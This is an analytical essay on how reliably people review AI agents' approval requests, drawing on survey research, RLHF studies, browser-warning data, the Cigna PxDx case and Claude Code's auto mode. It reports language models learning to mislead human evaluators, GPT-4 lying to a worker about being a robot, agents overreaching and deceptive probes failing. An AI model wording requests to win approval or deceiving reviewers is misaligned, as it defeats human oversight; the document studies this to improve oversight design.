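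Nobody knows the true share of hate speech in these tweets, so the experiment can't show which arrangement was best, but it does show that the requester's design can change the share labeled as hate speech by several percentage points. Agreement on individual tweets was also poor, though some disagreement would have appeared anyway because different people judged them in each version. Kern and colleagues then trained language models on each set of labels, and the models' predictions differed too. An agent that learns from people's answers could similarly be influenced by how it asked its questions.

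Examples in the instructions can influence answers more than the requester intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 collections of test questions that crowdworkers had written for language models. In each, they identified the most common pattern in the requester's examples, such as "How long did…". On average, 73% of the examples followed that pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions the workers wrote.

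To check whether the phrases simply suited the subject, Parmar and colleagues ran a small test with ten responses from graduate students. When the instructions for writing questions about the duration of events included examples, 68% of the students' questions used "how long", compared with 38% without examples. For another task, the share of questions asking for a name fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. The sample was tiny, and the students were writing questions rather than judging anything, but the results suggest a risk for agents. A reviewer who reads "Flag anything risky, such as deleted files" may look mainly for deleted files and pay less attention to a changed password. Parmar and colleagues recommend drawing varied examples at random from a large pool, which an agent could do easily.

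### Telling people what the work is for

Stating a question's purpose can supply a missing fact, as it did for the workers who judged movie recommendations. It can also motivate people, an effect Chandler and Kapelner tested separately. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers to mark cells in medical images. They thanked one group and explained that the labels would help researchers identify tumor cells. A second group heard only about "objects of interest". A third got the same description and a warning that its labels would be thrown away. The first image paid ten cents, and the pay fell by a cent per image until it reached two cents.

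Telling people the purpose of the task made them do more work but didn't clearly make them more accurate. In the group told about tumors, 80.6% labeled at least one image and 45.6% labeled five or more, compared with 76.2% and 37.1% in the group told no purpose. Accuracy, measured as the share of cells marked within two pixels of their center, was 0.7 percentage points higher in the tumor group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Workers who expected their labels to be thrown away were 7.2 percentage points less accurate than those told no purpose.

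That drop in quality matters more for oversight than the effect on quantity. A user who suspects that an approval prompt is a formality may take as little care as a worker who expects their labels to be discarded. The comparison is loose, because Chandler and Kapelner's workers had no stake in the images, but it suggests that an agent should make clear what a refusal would change.

The experiment also shows that a purpose doesn't have to be true to motivate people. Every worker saw images from a set of ten look-alikes that the researchers had made in an image editor. The labels were data for an economics experiment, yet the story about tumors got people to do more work for less money per hour. An agent could describe a routine errand as urgent medical research, and a stranger would have no way to check.

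### Whether people answer to please

One explanation for wording effects is that people guess which answer the requester wants and give it, which psychologists call a demand effect. If this were the main cause, agents would have trouble getting unbiased answers when they ask for permission, because users can usually guess that the agent is set up to go ahead.

The evidence from surveys is fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Telling some respondents which result the researchers expected didn't, on average, move the results in that direction. Even a 25-cent bonus for giving the expected answers changed the results only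 in some of the experiments, and the combined data showed no detectable effect.

The free-speech wording still changed people's answers, about as much as it had in earlier studies. Wording can therefore affect answers even when people aren't trying to please whoever is asking, probably by changing which considerations come to mind. This is less reassuring for oversight, and it suggests that a warning such as "the wording of this request may affect your answer" would do little good, since telling respondents what the experiment was about didn't weaken the effect.

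Perhaps the respondents weren't paying enough attention to give the answers the researchers wanted. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes this objection to Sood, and Mummolo and Peterson's own data partly support it, since many respondents couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. To please a researcher, respondents have to work out which answer would confirm the hypothesis. Pleasing an agent takes no thought if the button says "Approve", so inattention doesn't protect an approval prompt the way it protects a survey.

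Demand effects also aren't always zero. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth changed what participants in 11 standard tasks believed the researchers wanted. From the shifts in behavior, they estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that would be about 6.5 percentage points. They call such effects modest, which is fair for a laboratory study, but a 6.5-point shift could matter to a company that handles thousands of approvals a day.

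### Models that learn to win approval

A researcher who writes a survey question usually gains nothing when people answer yes, but a language model may have been trained to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this process trains the model to produce answers that sound right, whether or not they are correct.

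In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two small language models of the time. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgments.

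Training made people approve of the outputs more often but barely made the outputs more correct. Wen and colleagues also looked at just the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
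| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The reading results isolate the effect of wording unusually well because each question had only two possible answers. If the model was wrong both before and after training, it had picked the same wrong answer and only its argument had changed. The trained model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence. The programming result doesn't isolate the effect of wording as well because the trained model wrote different programs. These were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the students tried.

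The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. But readers had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), too little time to read it closely, and had to rely on the argument. The programming reward also came from automatic tests that imitated how people check code, not from people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from what the training rewarded and not from RLHF as such.

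These models had about seven billion parameters, and the size of the effect is weak evidence about today's agents. But the same pressure can affect a large commercial model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI had made other changes at the same time, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also concerns chat replies, not requests for permission.

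The same effect could easily occur with requests as with answers, however. Suppose an agent describes the same kind of action in two ways, and users approve 80% of requests with a plain description and 90% with a soothing one. If each approval lets the agent finish its task and earn a reward, training will favor the soothing description, even if all the extra approvals are for actions that users should have refused. A developer could prevent this by penalizing bad outcomes heavily enough, but only if someone discovers them.

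### Carelessness, training and deceit

A request can mislead because the agent worded it carelessly, because training shaped the wording, or because the agent means to deceive. The user may see the same sentence in each case. "Remove unused files?" could be a clumsy summary, a phrase that got approvals in training, or an attempt to hide that someone still uses the files.

Careless wording is likely to mislead people in both directions, making some harmless actions look alarming and some dangerous ones look safe. A developer can find the problem by testing different versions of a request, then fix it much as a survey researcher would. Wording shaped by training will probably favor approval, even if the model has no plan to mislead, just as Wen and colleagues' models had no instruction to do so. Better instructions may not remove this habit if the next round of training rewards it again.

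Calling a request deliberate deception requires evidence that the model had the relevant fact and chose words to create a false belief. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a 2023 test in which a worker hired to solve a CAPTCHA asked whether the requester was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, then claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers staged this single episode, prompting the model and helping it act, so it shows that a model could produce such a lie but not how often agents deceive people in ordinary use.

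Wen and colleagues conclude that a detector for built-in deception may not catch misleading habits that arise during ordinary training. They tested a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. An earlier version had distinguished bad outputs from good ones almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately built to write flawed code. On Wen and colleagues' own programming model, the probe did little better than chance.

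For routine approvals, a developer can have ordinary software, rather than the model, word the request. The software can fill in a fixed form with the exact command, the files it affects and whether the user can undo it, and can state both the gain and the loss, such as "recovers 200 records and loses 400". The developer can test the form by planting bad actions and asking some reviewers "Should I go ahead?" and others "Should I stop?" A form works less well for unusual questions, which need an explanation that only the model can write.

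## Time limits, pay per answer and interruptions

People in a hurry can give poor answers even to clear and complete requests. They may hurry because the agent will go ahead if nobody replies within a minute, or because the requester pays three cents per answer. Often the user just wants to get back to the work the agent interrupted.

### How speed trades against accuracy

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. Someone checking a payment notices one detail after another, and each moves the total toward yes or no, sometimes in the wrong direction. They answer once the total is far enough to one side.

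In the simplest version, the total starts at 0. It drifts toward the right answer at an average rate *v*, while random noise of strength *s* pushes it back and forth. The person answers correctly if the total reaches the threshold *a* first, and wrongly if it reaches −*a* first. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give the standard results:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

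mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. The decision time leaves out the moments needed to take in the question and press a button. With *v* = *s* = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Threshold *a* | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

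Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts the decision time by about 70%, but errors rise from 12% to 27%.

Harder questions need much more time. If the evidence is half as clear (*v* = 0.5), a person needs a threshold of 2 to still be right 88% of the time, and takes four times as long. A time limit that suits easy questions can therefore make answers to hard ones much less accurate. If the request contains no useful evidence, *v* is 0 and the person is right half the time however long they think. If the request is misleading enough to make *v* negative, thinking for longer makes the person more likely to be wrong.

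Hurrying is most harmful when a person already leans toward approval. The error formula in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) also covers a total that starts closer to one threshold. The table below applies it to a reviewer whose total starts at 0.5 on the approval side, again with *v* = *s* = 1.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped |
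|---|---|---|
| No lean, threshold 1 | 88% | 12% |
| No lean, hurried (threshold 0.75) | 82% | 18% |
| Leaning toward approval, threshold 1 | 64% | 3% |
| Leaning toward approval, hurried (threshold 0.75) | 41% | 3% |

The same time pressure lowers the neutral reviewer's catch rate by 6 percentage points and the leaning reviewer's by 23. The leaning reviewer's false-alarm rate hardly changes, so users would have no new reason to complain about needless refusals.

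These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't predict how people treat real approval prompts. According to *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information*, researchers typically apply the model to very fast choices. The model also assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate, which poorly describes someone who has to open a file to learn anything.

### Experiments with time limits

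In the model, people are less accurate when they must answer at a fixed time than when they take the same time on average but choose when to stop, because choosing lets them spend longer on unclear cases. With *v* = *s* = 1, someone who chooses when to stop and takes 0.76 units of time on average is right 88% of the time, compared with 81% for someone who must answer after exactly 0.76 units.

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a search topic. In their experiments, time limits improved the judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

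Details in Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, suggest that many workers improved because the "limit" made them look at the documents for longer. When workers could take as long as they liked, half of the judgments took about 13 seconds or less. In a later experiment, each document stayed on the screen for exactly 30 seconds and workers could not move on sooner. Agreement between the workers' majority answers and earlier careful judgments rose from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.61 for US workers, and from 0.47 to 0.50 for workers in India.

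A 15-second maximum, which let workers answer sooner, had much less effect. Kappa was 0.49 for US workers and 0.50 for those in India, almost the same as without a limit. Maddalena also concludes that an exact time works better than a maximum. The best duration is less certain, because kappa for US workers fluctuated, from 0.54 at 25 seconds to 0.61 at 30 and back to 0.54 at 37.5.

Even very short limits did little harm. When the document disappeared after three seconds, kappa was 0.39 for US workers, compared with 0.43 when they had up to 30 seconds. But workers always saw the 30-second documents first, while they were still getting used to the task, so the comparison probably understates the harm of the short limit. They could also keep thinking after the document disappeared.

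In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) had workers label images much faster and planned for their mistakes. Workers watched a stream of images, each visible for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. They reacted about 0.4 seconds late on average, when other images had replaced the dog. Five workers therefore saw the same images in different random orders. An image that repeatedly appeared shortly before someone pressed the key probably showed a dog.

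| | Three workers at their own pace | Five workers, 0.1 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Total worker time per image | 5.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Flagged images that were correct | 97% | 97% |
| Target images found | 96% | 81% |

This is an impressive saving for someone collecting pictures of dogs, who can make up for missed ones by searching more images. For a safety check, the catch rate in the last row matters most. The fast method missed 19% of the targets, nearly five times as many as the slow one. With ten workers, Krishna and colleagues raised the share found to 96%, still in about a fifth of the usual time.

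The fast method failed when workers had to notice that something was missing. When asked to react to images without a dog, they found just 31% of them. They found 90% only when each image stayed up for half a second. People who approve actions in a hurry may likewise miss a danger that comes from something missing, such as a backup.

Both experiments used questions that most people can answer by looking at the screen. Several people judged each item, and a single mistake did little harm. Maddalena's workers did worst on the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning. The thesis suggests that time limits suit general topics better, though the workers might have struggled with these two even with more time.

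People often can't answer an unfamiliar, high-stakes question from what is on the screen. An employee who has to approve a payment may need to open the supplier's record and make a phone call. Until then, *v* is close to 0. If these checks take four minutes and the agent pays after one minute without a reply, a careful employee can't do much better than a careless one. If the agent asks only one person, it also can't reduce the error by averaging answers. It would be safer to treat silence as a refusal and let the employee pause the timer.

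### What payment per answer rewards

A paid worker has to weigh the time spent on one question against the money from the next. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) describes this with a rate of correct answers:

rate = P(correct) / (mean decision time + delay before the next question)

A higher threshold makes each answer more reliable but leaves time for fewer answers, so this rate usually peaks at an intermediate threshold. A worker whose pay doesn't depend on being right has no financial reason to aim for that threshold.

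In the next table, *v* = *s* = 1, one unit of time is 10 seconds, and each new question takes 20 seconds to arrive. The last column gives the worker's score if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four.

| Threshold *a* | Correct | Answers per hour | Correct answers per hour | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing at once) | 50% | 180 | 90 | −270 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 161 | 118 | −56 |
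| 0.75 | 82% | 145 | 119 | 13 |
| 1 | 88% | 130 | 115 | 53 |
| 1.75 | 97% | 99 | 96 | 84 |

A worker who is paid the same for every answer earns the most by guessing. If only correct answers are paid, a threshold of 0.75 earns the most of these five, but 18% of the answers are still wrong. The most careful threshold earns the most only if there is a penalty for errors.

Real crowdworkers have more reason to be careful, because requesters can reject bad work and refuse to pay. Krishna and colleagues note that this threat makes workers examine even easy items slowly and carefully. Higher rewards may also help. In the model from *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control*, people can put effort into reducing the noise *s*, which makes them both faster and more accurate, and a larger reward makes that effort worthwhile.

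Rewarding or penalizing people for accuracy requires knowing which answers were right. An agent that asks for approval can seldom check this, and the harm from a wrong answer may appear weeks later or never. It can, however, immediately measure how quickly the person replied. Rating salaried reviewers by the number of requests they clear creates the same incentive as paying them per answer.

### Workers who ask a language model

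Payment per answer also rewards workers for passing the question to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarize research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about using a model. Asking them not to use one and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Both estimates are three years old and concern summaries, which chatbots write easily. Models have since become far more capable, so the share today could be much higher, particularly for written answers. For a yes-or-no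 question, a careless worker may find it quicker to click an answer than to consult a model.

The follow-up found that the machine-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use a model, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A requester who only wants a good summary might therefore accept machine assistance.

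When workers answer with a language model, they can defeat the purpose of having a person check an agent. The agent may pay for a human opinion and get one from the model it runs on, which is likely to make the same mistakes. The worker also passes on only the few sentences in the request, so the second model has less information than the agent. Asking more people only partly solves the problem. If 30% of workers use a model and the agent picks three at random, about 66% of such groups include at least one model-written answer, and in about 22% most of the answers come from a model.

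Telling workers that the requester wants their own judgment takes little effort and seems to help somewhat. A requester can also ask for something a chatbot can't supply, such as a new photograph of the place in question. Neither method does much to stop a user from asking an AI assistant in another window whether to press Approve.

### Interrupting other work

An agent's user usually isn't paid per answer, but each request takes time away from their own work. They have to stop, understand the question, answer it and find their place again. An agent that counts only the seconds between showing a prompt and receiving a click will miss most of that time.

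Suppose a programmer gets 20 approval prompts a day, and each takes 10 seconds to answer and another two minutes to recover from. Together they take about 43 minutes, of which just over three are spent answering. If the agent asks its questions in four groups of five, and the programmer needs two minutes to recover from each group, the total falls to about 11 minutes. The agent has to wait longer for some answers, so grouping suits questions that don't hold up the rest of its work. Groups also can't be too large, because attention fades over a long run of prompts.

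In this example, answering in five seconds instead of ten would save the programmer less than two of the 43 minutes. Once someone has stopped working to read a prompt, taking a few more seconds to answer carefully adds little to the time lost. It probably doesn't feel that way to them, because the prompt is all that still keeps them from their own work.

Interruptions may also make the answers worse, because people have to familiarize themselves with each new question. In Maddalena's experiment without time limits, every worker judged eight documents on one topic. For US workers, kappa averaged about 0.39 on the first two documents and 0.54 on the remaining six. Maddalena attributes the weak start to learning. For workers in India, kappa was about 0.47 on both, so the effect isn't certain. If it is real, an agent that asks unrelated questions one at a time would keep getting people's weaker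 first answers. Grouping questions by subject would then help more than grouping them only by time.

The experiment didn't interrupt anyone, however, and its workers had no other task to return to. A programmer holding the details of a difficult bug in mind may lose more when a prompt interrupts, and may have more reason to get rid of it quickly.

### Cigna's PxDx system

The US health insurer Cigna provides a large-scale example of people signing off on decisions that software has prepared. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis on the bill. If the combination isn't on Cigna's list of accepted ones, the software marks the claim for denial. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can deny it on medical grounds.

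In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files.

Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. The scorecards measured speed and not accuracy, though they weren't a form of payment per answer.

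If the doctors saw only codes that the software had already compared, they would have needed the patient's record as well as more time.

Even a reviewer who looks at the case can get it wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one patient's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would have left most mistakes undiscovered. Neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's reply gives the share of denials that were wrong.

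Cigna says this account is full of errors. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the review happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It describes the software as simple sorting technology without AI, and says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It also says that 94% of the claims in the process are paid automatically.

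A refused payment for a vitamin D test is less serious than refused treatment, and patients often don't have to pay the bill themselves. But the 94% figure covers claims that no doctor needed to see, so it doesn't answer the main accusation, which is about how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. Cigna says that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, but its reply gives no figure for how long they take.

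Two Cigna members filed a class-action complaint in California on July 24, 2023, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* (2023). State insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers had also asked the company for information. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that PxDx let Cigna evade the individual physician review that the law requires. The dispute is over whether an algorithm can provide the review required by California law or only a person can, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). Cigna called ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" when it asked the court to dismiss the case, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

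A federal court allowed the case to proceed on March 31, 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for until March 2027 to argue whether the case can go ahead as a class action. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027.

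## What happens when people are asked for permission again and again

The Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months answered the same kind of request about 2,000 times a day. Repetition on that scale can weaken judgment even when nobody is in a hurry. AI agents also send many approval prompts, and the right answer to almost all of them is yes.

### Warnings that people stop reading

People pay less attention to a signal that keeps repeating, an effect called habituation. This is often useful, because it lets people who live beside a railway sleep through the trains, but it becomes dangerous when one signal in a thousand matters and looks like all the others.

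*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied habituation among browser users by analyzing more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in May and June 2013. Many of the warnings concerned certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. An invalid certificate can mean that an attacker is posing as the site or that someone set up the server badly.

Chrome users clicked through 70% of certificate warnings, and they were quickest to dismiss the kind they saw most. The most common error accounted for 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through 82% of these, and about half of their clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, which accounted for 18% of the warnings, users clicked through 57%, and half of their clicks came within 2.7 seconds.

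Akhawe and Felt consider this pattern a sign of warning fatigue, but they did not assign the errors at random. The most common error tends to appear on every visit to the same site, so some users may have known from experience that the site was safe. An expired certificate is more surprising because the site worked normally before it expired.

People clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake login pages, nearly all of which were correct. People seem to learn how reliable each type of warning is, and to give little weight to a certificate warning after ten false ones. Approval prompts are an even weaker sign of trouble than certificate warnings, because a browser shows a warning only when it has detected a problem, while an agent that must ask about every command interrupts whether or not anything is wrong.

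Browser warnings gained little from an extra click or an optional explanation. Chrome users clicked through malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Chrome's certificate warnings also had a "Help me understand" button that explained the error, but users clicked it on 1.6% of the warnings. Adding "Are you sure?" or a "Details" link to an approval prompt may therefore achieve little.

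### Dangers that people rarely see

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate roughly quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Unlike habituation, this effect depends on the share of items that are dangerous rather than on how many items a person has seen.

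Experienced professionals are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old breast scans to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the added scans showed cancer, but they were spread out so that only about 1% of all the scans the radiologists read showed it. No radiologist reported noticing an added case. Six of the radiologists later read only those 100 scans in a laboratory session, so half of the scans they read there showed cancer.

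| | Cancers missed | Healthy scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found 7 of the 15 cancers that had gone unnoticed in the clinic. In signal detection terms, the response threshold was higher in the clinic than in the laboratory (0.8 against 0.6), and sensitivity was lower (1.4 against 1.8). In the clinic, radiologists seem to have both demanded stronger evidence and been worse at telling when cancer was present. The division between these two effects is uncertain, because the difference in false alarms wasn't statistically significant and a clinic differs from a laboratory in more than the number of cancers. But a lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the clinic was where the radiologists believed that patients' lives depended on them.

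The effect can be much larger for very rare items. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approval prompt for a destructive command could easily be that rare.

People approve some dangerous actions out of habit. Someone who has pressed the same key a hundred times may press it again just as they notice the problem. Giving people a few seconds to cancel an approval would help in these cases, but not when they never noticed the danger.

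### The test with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking most of its users to approve each action. In the new default, called auto mode, a separate model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on how well people review commands.

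A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout.

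The fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from habituation, though tiredness could also play a part. Differences between the testers could too, because people who click without reading get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from repetition.

The starting point of 17% may matter more than the fall. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures. They may have picked up the habit of approving in earlier work, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

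The test setting may well have mattered. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%, but nobody has measured how much more.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was changing its product and wanted users to accept the change. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the automated check. Without those rates, it can't show which was better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

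Even so, the gap between the testers and the automated check is too large to dismiss. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because if 995 of 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them.

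Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. Anthropic treats this as evidence that people examine plans more closely than commands, which is plausible because a plan describes what the agent intends in terms the user can understand. But users often reject a plan just to ask for a better one. They might prefer another design even when the plan poses no danger, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

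The effort people put into avoiding the prompts is better evidence that they find them burdensome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow only a harmless tool, but many allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. Some of these users may be watching the agent and interrupting it instead, as Anthropic's earlier usage study suggested.

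*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Some reports involved both problems.

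*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with people who work in software, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Developers should therefore be careful about treating past approvals as a record of what users want. A system that learned from them could make a permanent rule out of an approval that someone gave without paying attention.

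### What a "yes" is worth

How much safer is an action because a person has approved it? Let *q* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *H* the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The share of approved actions that are dangerous is

*q*(1 − *H*) / [*q*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *F*)].

If 5 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and people stop 13.6% of those and 3% of the rest, they stop 0.68 dangerous actions on average and approve 4.32. They also stop about 30 harmless actions and approve 965. About 0.45% of the approved actions (4.32 of 969) are dangerous, compared with 0.50% of all actions before review.

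The calculation is only a rough guide. The 13.6% comes from paid testers who saw a planted command, while the 3% comes from real users, some of whose refusals were surely justified. The figure of 5 in 1,000 is invented. The conclusion is still fairly robust, because asking for approval can't reduce the danger much when people approve most dangerous actions.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped | Danger among approved actions |
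|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0.50% |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.49% |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 3% | 0.45% |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.43% |
| Attentive reviewer (invented) | 80% | 5% | 0.11% |

After 50 prompts, a yes carries almost no information. The reviewer refuses dangerous actions hardly more often than harmless ones.

Refusals are somewhat more informative than approvals. About 2.2% of the actions the average tester refuses are dangerous, more than four times the share among all actions reviewed. But the tester still refuses about 44 harmless actions for each dangerous one.

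If each prompt takes 10 seconds, answering all 1,000 takes 2.8 hours, which works out to about four hours of work per dangerous action stopped. That could still be worthwhile if the action would have erased a company's customer records, but not if the user could have undone the mistake in a minute.

### Three ways of giving permission

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better when they decide in advance. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel plans and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task authorized. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading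 private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run automatically and sent ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

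| Permission design | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Person writes standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

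"Ask", the middle option between "allow" and "never", protects a person only as well as their later answers do. The clearest example is reading private information, for which 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Neither of the two actions of this kind was necessary, so "never" would have blocked both without hindering the tasks. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and wanting to decide each case separately is reasonable.

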